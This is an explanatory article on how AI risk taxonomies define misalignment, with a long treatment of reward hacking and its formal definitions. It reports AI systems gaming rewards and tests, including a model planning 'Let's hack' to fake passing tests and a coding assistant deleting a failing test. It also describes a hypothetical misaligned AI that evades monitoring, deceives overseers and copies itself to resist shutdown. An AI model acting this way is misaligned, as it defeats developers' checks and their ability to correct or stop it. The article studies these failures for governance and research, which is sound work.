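# How AI risk taxonomies define misaligned behaviour: reward hacking, goal misgeneralisation and dangerous capabilities

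## Risk taxonomies and the terms they use

An AI risk taxonomy is a structured list of the ways artificial intelligence can cause harm, with a definition for each category. These lists usually cover discrimination, privacy, fraud and misinformation, and most also cover misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system does or aims at and what people want of it. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a database of the same name, containing 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks. The researchers found that authors often use one word for different problems and different words for the same one. On the database's home page, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative presents it as a common frame of reference for developers, businesses, auditors and regulators.

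Writing an AI risk taxonomy involves choosing among several accurate descriptions of the same problem, and institutions then act on that choice. Suppose a sales assistant in an electronics shop works on commission and talks customers into extended warranties by falsely telling them that the law gives them no other protection. The shop's owner could accurately record this as "bad pay scheme", "lying to customers", "unusually persuasive staff" or "customers out of pocket". An owner who writes down the first will look at the pay scheme, while one who writes down the last will count refunds.

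### What depends on the wording

In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI (the text is on artificialintelligenceact.eu) must always assess four risks from their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Code also lists 14 capabilities and ten tendencies of models as possible sources of risk, but tests for them may not exist. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used language models to match 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks against those lists. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and no question in any benchmark concerned evading human oversight or self-replication. The Code's wording made this gap visible, but the absence of such questions is weaker evidence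 than it seems. Nine-tenths of the questions came from a general-knowledge exam and a test of social bias, where nobody would expect to find those topics, and the count leaves out the tests that companies run privately.

Auditors need still finer wording, because the severity they assign to a given leak rate depends on which kind of leak they take it to be. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) describe how their own auditing firm grades a named risk. Their worked example grades leakage of personal information, using published results for an early version of GPT-4. Someone puts an email address into the model's context, and the auditor measures how often the model later reveals it. The rate was 0% when the prompt contained no example of such a disclosure, 51% after one example and 84% after three. The firm converts these rates to severities of 1, 4 and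 5 out of 5 and bases the grade on the worst one, which gives an E, the lowest grade. A 51% rate for addresses memorised in training would have had a severity of 5 instead of 4, because the top band starts at 30% for memorisation and 60% for disclosure.

Legal duties to report also depend on definitions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, covers some events in which nobody has come to harm. One is a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows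 a materially increased risk of catastrophe. If an engineer catches the deception before it causes harm, the developer has 15 days to report it in California but probably has nothing to report under the EU definition. The EU Code does set a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which include a model copying out its own weights, the numbers that make it up.

Counts of misaligned behaviour depend on how incidents are defined and where they are collected. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports, hosts an automatic classification of 988 incidents under the MIT Repository's categories. It puts 261 of them in the domain for system safety and failures, including 253 under lack of capability or robustness. That leaves at most eight for the domain's other entries, including the one for misaligned AI. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer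 Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) found 698 "scheming-related" incidents in the six months from October 2025 to March 2026. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but a single action against a user's intentions or a company's policy can qualify as "scheming-related". The difference in wording explains only part of the gap, since the study searched posts on X rather than the news. Simon Mylius worked on both counts, so a difference in outlook between the teams is an unlikely explanation. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluation organisation METR, leaves out evaluations designed to elicit misaligned behaviour, which excludes the staged experiments that have drawn much of the public attention.

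Applying risk terms takes judgement even when people agree on the terms. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers classified the same ten incidents under the same instructions. Their agreement on the severity of the harms was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but both reviewers had a background in AI research and worked from identical reports.

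### Cause, behaviour, capability and harm

The owner's four labels for the sales assistant are of different kinds, and each calls for different evidence.

| What the category names | In the shop | In an AI taxonomy | Evidence that would settle a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cause | Pay by commission | Training that rewarded the wrong thing | The history of how the system came to act this way |
| A behaviour | Misleading customers | Giving false reports to a supervisor | A record of what happened |
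| A capability | A gift for persuasion | The ability to deceive | A test in which the system does its best |
| A harm | Customers out of pocket | Injury, financial loss | The effects on people |

The kinds can easily occur separately. A sales assistant on a fixed salary may also lie, a persuasive one may be honest, and one who lies badly may cost nobody any money because no customer believes the lie.

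Published definitions often fail to separate what a model can do, what it tends to do and what it has done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes deception in a table of capabilities that could contribute to loss of control, but defines it as "behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others". The EU Code has nearly the same definition in its glossary, and lists the ability to deceive among model capabilities and the harmful use of that ability among model tendencies. A reader who sees only the word "deception" in a report on a model can't tell whether the model deceived someone, tends to deceive or is merely able to. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) includes reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation in a list of eight "capability-focused properties", although both are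 ways training can go wrong.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that clashing legal definitions cause real friction, because a definition determines who owes what to whom, but that having several taxonomies can be an advantage. One taxonomy may record why an incident occurred and another what harm it did, and a database can use both. That seems right as long as each taxonomy covers only one of these questions. The MIT Repository classifies every risk twice, once by cause and once by area of harm, but its entry for misaligned AI, which is in the list of harms, mentions causes, behaviours and capabilities together.

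### How a system learns from reward

Developers first have a model learn patterns from an enormous collection of text, images and other data. Later they use reinforcement learning, which repeats the same steps many times. The model produces an answer or takes an action, a scoring procedure gives the result a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the reward commonly comes from human preferences between outputs or, in areas such as mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is correct.

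Training produces a policy, which is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. The policy determines how likely each possible action is in any situation. It is spread across the system's weights rather than written down by anyone, and developers learn about it mostly by watching what the system does.

The true objective is what the developers want from the system. They can seldom measure it directly, so they train the system on a proxy reward, a score that stands in for it. Similarly, a shop owner might want customers to leave with things they need, but pay staff by the sale because sales are easy to count.

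Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 customers would benefit from the warranty. An honest pitch sells it to those 30, while a misleading pitch sells it to the same 30 and 40 others. At £10 commission per sale, the assistant earns £300 with the honest pitch and £700 with the misleading one. If the owner counts each useful sale as plus one and each useless sale as minus one, the honest pitch scores 30 and the misleading pitch scores 30 − 40 = −10. The misleading pitch more than doubles commission, the proxy, but makes the owner's score negative. If commission alone shapes the assistant's habits, the assistant will learn the misleading pitch, though the owner never asked for it.

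The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which AI systems received feedback on their answers during training. The systems became more persuasive to the people grading them, but their answers were no more accurate than before. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system gets a high proxy reward through behaviour its designers did not intend. The term has several formal definitions.

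Reward is probably not the only source of misaligned behaviour. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the data from the first stage of training already contain human cheating, bias and deception for the model to imitate. A model may therefore have learned to lie long before it is trained with rewards.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

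A capability is what a system is able to do if it tries or someone asks. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a stricter version from philosophy, on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The condition matters because a failed test can mean either that the system couldn't do the task or that it didn't do its best. For this reason, the EU Code requires companies to try to draw out a model's full abilities before measuring them. The owner could find out whether the assistant can tell a convincing lie by asking for one in a role-play, but that wouldn't show what the assistant says to customers.

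A propensity is what a system tends to do without anyone asking for it. If the assistant regularly misleads customers when nobody has suggested it, that is a propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that propensities need their own mathematics. For capabilities they take over a standard model from educational testing:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

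Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ how sharply the odds change around that difficulty, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. The factor $A$ scales the peak to 1. One of their examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). An overly cautious system takes the $10, and a reckless one chooses the 1% chance of $500.

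The researchers tested six families of language models on four mild traits, such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, deliberately pushing each model's propensities in one direction or the other. Estimates from one set of tasks predicted behaviour on new tasks, and predictions based on both capabilities and propensities were better than those based on either alone. This is fair evidence that propensities can be measured, but it doesn't show whether the method would work on a propensity to deceive, where the system might behave differently under test.

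An affordance is something a system's surroundings let it do. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of a model that can't correspond by email, even if it is capable of doing so, until someone connects it to the infrastructure for sending and receiving messages. Lack of supervision is also an affordance, since a shop assistant left alone at the counter can do things that the owner's presence would prevent.

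According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control requires sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity to do so.

### Four ways of defining misalignment

Under this scheme misalignment looks like a propensity, and the EU Code lists it as one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also defines it in its main text as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. A box in the same chapter defines it by the goals a model has acquired, and mentions only the developers' intentions. It matters whose intentions count, because a shop assistant who misleads customers into buying warranties may be well aligned with a shop whose owner quietly enjoys the income, but badly misaligned with the customers.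 Defining misalignment by goals also matters, because an assistant may mislead people out of habit, with no goal of doing so.

Other definitions start from somewhere else altogether. Four approaches recur:

- A definition by cause in training calls a system misaligned when its unwanted behaviour comes from a particular fault in how it learned, such as a reward for the wrong thing, or a wrong lesson drawn from the right reward.
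- A definition by capability brings into the category what the system could do, such as deceive people or recognise that it is under test, whether or not it tends to.
- A definition by knowledge and intention keeps the term for a system that acts against what its developers want and, in some sense, knows that it is doing so.
- A definition by lost control asks whether people can still reliably direct, modify or shut down the system, whatever led it to act as it does.

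## The MIT AI Risk Repository's definition of misaligned AI

The MIT AI Risk Repository's entry on misaligned AI (7.1) mixes causes, behaviours and capabilities. This mixture is easier to understand given that Slattery and colleagues were sorting what other people had written about AI risk, and those people disagreed about what misalignment is.

### How the researchers built the Repository

The team looked for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. Their search returned 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of these using software that learns from the screeners' choices and puts promising records first. They stopped when they were no longer finding relevant records. They then read 91 documents in full and kept 43, which supplied the 777 risks in the first version in 2024. Experts and members of the public have since suggested another 122 documents. The team accepted 22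 by March 2025 and nine more by December 2025, which brought the Repository to 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

The team excluded documents about a single kind of risk, such as papers devoted to reward hacking. A government's general list of risks qualifies even if it gives misalignment only one line. With a few exceptions, such as a long survey of AI alignment by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), the Repository therefore records how generalists describe misalignment, and specialists may well describe it differently.

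The researchers classified the risks using best-fit framework synthesis, which meant sorting them into an existing classification and changing the categories where risks didn't fit. They based the list of harms on a 2022 taxonomy of language model risks by Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, which has six areas, including misinformation and malicious use. One researcher tried to sort 100 risks into it. Many of those that didn't fit concerned the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, so the team added a seventh area, whose first entry was AI pursuing its own goals. A second batch of 100 risks led to smaller changes.

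After the same researcher coded the remaining 577 risks and showed the others the result, the team split entry 7.1 in two because it combined how systems behave with what they can do. Behaviour stayed in 7.1, and capabilities moved to a new entry, 7.2.

The coders recorded each risk as its source presents it and tried not to infer what the authors might have meant. They put each risk under the single most relevant entry, even when several applied. Usually one person coded a risk and discussed it with the team if necessary. The team has not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way, and regards this as a limitation.

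### Whose goals count

The title of 7.1 is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". The definition beneath it opens more broadly, with systems that "act in conflict with ethical standards or human goals or values". A system can do that without having goals of its own. For example, a chatbot might flatter its users because people rated flattering answers highly during training, although its developers wanted honest answers. This chatbot meets the definition's opening condition. Whether it also fits the title depends on whether pleasing people is one of its "own goals", which is much harder to establish than the flattery.

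The definition then emphasises "the goals of designers or users". It therefore includes at least three standards (designers' goals, users' goals and ethics), and because "or" connects them, conflict with any one is enough. If the shop's owner wants customers misled, an assistant who obeys breaches ethical standards and one who refuses defies the owner, so the definition covers both. Read literally, it also covers a chatbot that refuses to write a phishing email, because the refusal conflicts with the user's goal, though hardly anyone would call that chatbot misaligned.

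The Repository's definition is usefully broad because it has to accommodate authors who disagree about whose goals matter. A stricter definition would have forced the coders to drop some of these authors' work or classify it elsewhere. But the breadth becomes a problem when someone uses the definition to decide whether a particular system is misaligned, because that requires settling which standard takes priority.

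### What "introduced by humans" covers

The second sentence of the definition covers the causes of misaligned behaviours, which "may be introduced by humans during design and development", for example through reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, a system that was rewarded for the right behaviour in training stays competent in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal.

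"Introduced by humans" is an odd description of reward hacking or goal misgeneralisation. In reward hacking, developers write a flawed score and training produces behaviour that exploits the flaw. In goal misgeneralisation, the score may have no flaw. Developers choose the reward and the training situations in both cases, so it's fair to hold them responsible for those conditions, but they don't put the behaviour into the model themselves. The phrase would better suit sabotage, such as an employee deliberately training a model to lie.

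The phrase "during design and development" is also narrower than the longer description of 7.1 in the paper's supplement. There, Slattery and colleagues add reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, and goal drift, in which its goals change over time. Goals could drift after a system has gone into use. The short definition uses the word "may", so it doesn't exclude such cases, but a reader who relied on that definition alone wouldn't know to look for them.

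The longer description also differs in that it is mostly about advanced systems that escape human control and cause permanent, severe harm. It begins with the possibility that AI will rival or surpass human intelligence. The short definition requires neither advanced capabilities nor severe harm. It easily covers a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make the test suite pass, which is very different from the scenario in the supplement.

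### Dangerous capabilities in both entries

A misaligned system may use the capabilities in 7.1, such as manipulation, deception and situational awareness (a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances), to gain power or reach some other goal. The supplement draws on the researchers' sources to describe a hypothetical sequence in which several of these capabilities work together. Situational awareness lets the system recognise when nobody is monitoring it, and deception hides its aims from users. Persuasion gets people to give it resources, which it uses to improve and copy itself, and the copies make it harder to shut down.

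Entry 7.2, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", covers systems that develop, gain access to or receive capabilities that increase their potential for mass harm. It also covers affordances, such as a tool that a user has connected. The entry lists misalignment as one of three ways the harm could come about, alongside malicious people and a failure in the system.

The team created 7.2 to separate capabilities from behaviour, but several terms are still in both entries.

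| Term | Role in 7.1 | Role in 7.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | A tool of the misaligned system | A capability |
| Manipulation | A tool | A capability, together with persuasion |
| Situational awareness | A tool | A capability |
| Self-proliferation (a system spreading copies of itself) | An aim | A capability |
| Seeking power | An aim | Not listed |
| Reward hacking and goal misgeneralisation | Possible causes | Not listed |
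| Weapons development, cyber-offence, political strategy, AI development | Not listed | Capabilities |

Some overlap is reasonable, because an account of misaligned behaviour has to mention the abilities that make it possible, but the overlap makes sources harder to code. A warning about "AI deceiving its overseers" could belong under either entry, and the coder has to choose one. A warning about AI manipulating people might also belong under 4.3, which covers people who use AI for fraud and targeted manipulation.

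Distinguishing 7.1 from 7.3, lack of capability or robustness, raises a similar difficulty. The supplement's example of 7.3 is a healthcare system that prioritises patients in a way that is technically effective but immoral, because it can't properly weigh principles such as justice. That system also meets the first condition of 7.1, acting in conflict with ethical standards. Placing it under 7.3 makes much more sense if 7.1 is for systems with goals of their own, as its title suggests, than if 7.1 is for any system that acts against ethical standards.

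### "Result in" or "result from"

Two versions of the 7.1 definition are in circulation, and they reverse cause and effect. In the journal version of March 2026, misaligned behaviours may arise in development "and may result in AI using dangerous capabilities". The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page has the same wording. On the Repository's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative instead uses "or may result from AI using dangerous capabilities". Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the Repository, use the website's version in *Unmitigated?*, their October study of company disclosures.

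The two orders are:

- **"Result in":** a fault in development → misaligned behaviour → use of dangerous capabilities → power or other goals.
- **"Result from":** a fault in development, or the use of dangerous capabilities → misaligned behaviour.

In the shop example, the first version would be that commission teaches the assistant to chase sales whatever the consequences, and the assistant then uses a gift for persuasion to get them. In the second version, using that gift could itself make the assistant act against the owner's wishes, even with nothing wrong in the pay scheme.

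The difference affects what an investigator would do after catching a model in a deception. Under "result in", the deception is a result of misalignment, so the investigator would look for the fault in training that gave the model a reason to deceive. Under "result from", the use of deception may itself have caused the misalignment, so the investigator could reasonably stop there and recommend limiting the capability. Both versions use "may", so neither requires dangerous capabilities, and a system that works against its users by harmless means can count as misaligned under either.

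"Result in" is the more coherent of the two. A system that deceives people to seek power already has an aim that conflicts with theirs, so the deception can't be the source of its misalignment. The supplement mostly follows this order, since it describes misaligned systems acquiring and using capabilities to evade control. One sentence in its account of 7.2 is closer to the other order because it raises the possibility that having dangerous capabilities could be enough for people to lose control of a system. But people might lose control of a system for reasons other than its goals, so this sentence doesn't support the claim that using a capability produces misalignment.

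The supplement's log of changes to the taxonomy explains the split between 7.1 and 7.2 but not the difference in wording, so anyone who quotes the definition should name the version.

### What the database contains under 7.1

In the March 2026 version, subdomain 7.1 accounts for 7% of all risks and appears in 49% of documents, while 7.2 accounts for 5% and appears in 26%. The figures were almost the same in the 65-document version of 2025, at 7% and 48% for 7.1 and 4% and 25% for 7.2. The percentages of risks are shares of the entries listed in the source documents, so they reflect how finely authors divide a risk, not how serious they think it is. An author who considers misalignment the gravest risk but gives it a single heading adds one entry, while one who divides it into ten kinds adds ten.

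The supplement also shows which documents contribute to each entry. Two of the 74 had no risks that the coders could use. Of the other 72, 35 have a risk under 7.1 and 19 have one under 7.2, including 17 that have both. Nearly all the documents that list dangerous capabilities also list misalignment, but about half of those that list misalignment have no separate risk for capabilities. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which the supplement cites for much of its account of 7.2, is one of the two documents that list dangerous capabilities but not misalignment.

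The Repository's other classification sorts risks by cause, including who or what a source presents as responsible and whether the risk is intentional. A risk counts as intentional if the outcome is an expected result of pursuing a goal, whether a person's or an AI system's.

| How sources present the risk | 7.1, misaligned AI | 7.2, dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system causes it | 74% | 90% |
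| Humans cause it | 8% | 7% |
| Other or unclear cause | 18% | 3% |
| Intentional | 52% | 70% |
| Unintentional | 14% | 14% |
| Intention unclear | 34% | 16% |

These figures fit poorly with the definition of 7.1, which lists humans first among the causes. Only 8% of the risks under 7.1 are attributed to humans. Just 4% are both human and unintentional, the category where a developer's badly chosen reward would naturally fall, while 51% are intentional acts of an AI system. So the typical source describes a system pursuing a goal at people's expense and attributes the result to the system. This doesn't show that training faults are rare, because a source can describe what a system might do without explaining how it came to do it.

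The figures for 7.2 are stranger, because the coders attributed 90% of these risks to the decisions or actions of AI systems, and having an ability is neither. Many of the sources probably describe capabilities in use, which would mean that behaviour and capability are less distinct in the data than in the definitions. Slattery and colleagues take the high share of intentional risks in 7.2, along with a similar share for attacks on AI systems, as a sign of concern about "the purposeful manipulation of AI technologies". That explanation fits the attacks, where 69% of risks are intentional acts by humans, but not 7.2, where the figure is 1%.

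The risks under 7.1 differ in kind as well as in cause. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) contributes "goal-related failures", in which an assistant competently pursues the wrong thing. For instance, the assistant might compare many plans and carry out the one that scores best on a measure that leaves out something people care about. Showing that such a failure had occurred would require comparing what the assistant was pursuing with what people wanted from it.

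The 2025 International AI Safety Report contributes the concept of loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The term describes a situation and doesn't specify what the system was trying to do, if anything. The evidence for it would be that people had tried to direct or stop a system and couldn't.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, contributes the risk of AI becoming uncontrollable. It describes systems that obtain outside resources, copy themselves, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. This list combines several behaviours with a mental property, self-awareness, and the framework barely explains how a system would develop any of them. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) adds goal drift,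 a process through which a system that passed every check at release could still come into conflict with its users later.

Each of these belongs in a broad category for AI that works against people, but they would need quite different remedies. A better reward might prevent a goal-related failure but do nothing about drift. A reliable off switch would help with loss of control but wouldn't change the assistant's goals. So when a company reports having "addressed 7.1", readers learn little about which of these problems it has dealt with.

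### How experts and companies treat the two entries

Two studies from 2026 use the Repository's 24 entries to compare risks. In one, a Delphi survey reported by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts on AI risk rated the likely harm from each entry between 2025 and 2030. They gave ratings over several rounds and could revise them after seeing how the group answered. They expected the most severe harms to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. For 18 of the 24 entries, they estimated a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, if organisations took no further measures against AI risks.

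The high rating for dangerous capabilities doesn't measure concern about misalignment alone, because entry 7.2 also includes harm from criminals and accidents. The entry overlaps with the one on weapons and cyberattacks, so an expert worried about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen could reasonably have rated both highly. Saeri and colleagues count misalignment among the other severe risks, outside the top five.

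Their own study examined whether large companies publicly acknowledge these risks. It covered the world's 100 largest listed companies as of December 2025 and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model coded the passages that mentioned AI, and people checked the results.

Of the 100 largest companies, 13 develop general-purpose AI. Eleven of the 13 (85%) acknowledged discrimination as a risk, and two (15%) acknowledged misalignment. None of the other 87 companies acknowledged misalignment, and only four of the 100 acknowledged dangerous capabilities. Across the whole list, there was no clear relationship between how severe the experts considered a risk and how many companies mentioned it (rank correlation −0.16, 95% confidence interval −0.54 to 0.28).

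The 15% figure comes from a sample of companies that were on the stock market in December 2025. This excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, so the figure doesn't describe the developers of the most advanced AI. OpenAI and Anthropic have published a good deal about misalignment, so including them would probably have raised the figure. The researchers collected most of the documents in January and February 2026, and some companies will have published more since. They emailed 178 of the companies to ask for corrections, but only 16 replied.

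Saeri and colleagues point out that public acknowledgement is an imperfect guide to what companies do. A company may work on a risk without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. Overlaps between entries could also affect the counts. A company that warns investors that its AI "may behave unexpectedly" might mean misalignment, but a coder could easily put the warning under lack of capability or robustness, which 18 of the top 100 acknowledged. And with only 13 developers, a single company changes the percentage by almost eight points. Even so, nine more developers would have to acknowledge misalignment to match the number that acknowledged discrimination.

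## Misalignment defined by its cause: reward hacking

The strongest argument for defining misalignment by its origin in training is that developers can find and fix a cause before it harms anyone. Harm shows up only later, and a dangerous capability may never lead to any, but developers can inspect a flawed score as soon as it is written. The shop's owner could calculate, before hiring anybody, that the misleading pitch earns £700 and the honest one £300. Changing the pay scheme would also change the incentives of every future assistant, whereas sacking one dishonest assistant would leave the next with the same reason to lie.

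AI developers can sometimes do a similar calculation. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) describes training tasks in which a shortcut that breaks the rules is certain to earn more than any strategy that follows them. Let $U_c$ be an upper limit on what a rule-following strategy can earn, and $V(\tau_s)$ the value of the shortcut. If $V(\tau_s) > U_c$, the reward conflicts with the rules, and a developer can know this without training a model. The proposed remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every run that breaks the rules. This requires a reliable check for violations, which the researchers built into their tasks.

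*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) says that most examples of reward hacking in earlier research were benign and that developers could typically resolve the problem by changing the objective. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

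### How a proxy parts from the true objective

Reward hacking often begins with a sensible choice of proxy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true objective is to keep everyone's journeys short, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys.

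Training then favours whatever raises the average speed, which at first may well shorten journeys too. Eventually the self-driving cars learn to stop on the slip roads and block them, which human drivers hardly ever do. Traffic already on the motorway speeds up, so the average rises, but the cars behind the blockage are stuck. Average speed was a good proxy within the range of behaviour the designers had in mind, but training moved the cars outside that range.

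The proxy and true rewards can diverge abruptly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which both rewards rose until the true reward suddenly collapsed and the proxy kept rising. A developer who watched only the proxy would have seen steady progress.

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the points would reflect racing ability. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still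 scored 20% more on average than human players.

The points for targets are an example of reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal because the goal alone is hard to learn from. DeepMind (2020) notes that shaping can change which policy is best unless the small rewards are "potential-based". Roughly speaking, potential-based rewards cancel out over any closed loop, so an agent gains nothing by circling, whereas the CoastRunners targets gave points again on every lap.

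OpenAI suggested letting the agent imitate human players, having people rate its play, or training it on many racing games so that it would learn the usual goal of a race. All three change what the agent learns from, which is the kind of fix that follows from defining misalignment by its cause. Under the MIT categories, the AI Incident Database lists the AI as the main cause of the event and "post-deployment" as its timing, although OpenAI blamed the reward and was using the game as an internal benchmark. Someone searching the database for faults that developers introduced before release would therefore miss this case, even though it is the standard example.

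Language models find similar shortcuts in programming tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reproduces reasoning that OpenAI models wrote during training. In one passage, which ends "Let's hack," a model plans to skip the actual work and return "success" immediately because the tests only run the main function and check what it returns.

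### Two formal definitions

Researchers have tried to state exactly when a proxy is at fault. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy, and $J(\pi, R)$ for the reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J(\pi, \tilde{R}) < J(\pi', \tilde{R}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi, R) > J(\pi', R)$$

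In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. It doesn't matter whether training would ever make that change.

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, such as normal human driving. They require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy, since otherwise it was never a reasonable proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy does worse than the base policy by the true measure:

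$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

An example in Skalse and colleagues' paper, about a cleaning robot, shows how the definitions differ. The owner values a clean attic at 1, a clean bedroom at 1.5 and a clean kitchen at 3, but the proxy reward is one point for any clean room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom earns 2 proxy points and is worth 2.5 to the owner, while cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 proxy point and is worth 3. The first policy scores higher on the proxy but is worth less to the owner, so the proxy is hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition.

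If the robot has time for every room, though, it gets the highest proxy score by cleaning all three, which is also what the owner wants most. This would not be reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Now suppose the battery lasts for either the kitchen alone or the two smaller rooms. The robot will choose the smaller rooms, worth 2.5, and whether this is reward hacking depends on who cleaned before. In the table, the previous cleaner did the kitchen on some days and nothing on the others, so the proxy and true reward are perfectly correlated.

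| Battery | Previous cleaner (base policy) | True value before | True value after optimising the proxy | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for all rooms | Kitchen on 9 days in 10 | 2.7 | 5.5 | Hackable | Not hackable |
| Kitchen or the other two | Kitchen on 9 days in 10 | 2.7 | 2.5 | Hackable | Hackable |
| Kitchen or the other two | Kitchen on 5 days in 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Hackable | Not hackable |

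Skalse and colleagues' definition is extremely strict. They prove that if a system may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or, trivially, if one of the two rewards rates all policies equally. Nearly every score a developer could write down is therefore hackable. They acknowledge that the definition is conservative, but defend it on the grounds that nobody can predict which policies training will pass through. The definition is more useful as a general warning about proxies than for identifying faulty ones.

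Laidlaw and colleagues' definition picks out cases that most people would recognise as reward hacking, but it is lenient when the base policy is poor. In the bottom row of the table, the robot never cleans the room that matters most to its owner, but the definition doesn't count this as hacking because the previous cleaner was worse.

Their experiments support the definition and also suggest a remedy. In the traffic simulator, optimising the proxy took the true reward from −2,280 to −57,380. In a simulator of insulin treatment, where the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin, it fell from −72,600 to −599,000. They then trained policies with a charge for straying from the base policy:

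$$\text{maximise} \quad J(\pi, \tilde{R}) - \lambda \sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\pi_{\text{base}}})}$$

Here $\mu_\pi$ describes how often a policy reaches each situation and takes each action there, and $\chi^2$ measures how far that pattern is from the base policy's. The weight $\lambda$ can be smaller when the proxy correlates more closely with the true reward. With this penalty, the true rewards were −1,150 for traffic and −47,600 for insulin, both better than the base policy's. These results use the best value of $\lambda$ for each simulator, which the researchers could identify because they had written the true reward themselves. Developers who use a proxy because they can't measure the true reward couldn't choose $\lambda$ this way.

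Marklund and colleagues doubt that repairing objectives will be enough for much more capable systems. They consider objectives that score only outcomes, such as the number of power cuts on an electricity grid, and an agent that finds the best possible policy for its objective. If $r^*$ is the true reward and $\hat{r}$ the proxy, a fixed-length message conveying the designer's preferences must contain at least $I(r^*; \hat{r})$ bits, the amount of information the proxy carries about the true reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, a safe objective would need impractically many bits. A clumsy agent is safe under the same conditions, because it takes skill to reach the extreme outcomes that happen to score highly under a flawed objective. No present system optimises its objective so completely, so the proof gives little indication of how soon this would matter. But it weakens the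 inference from the harmless boat that developers can always repair the score in time.
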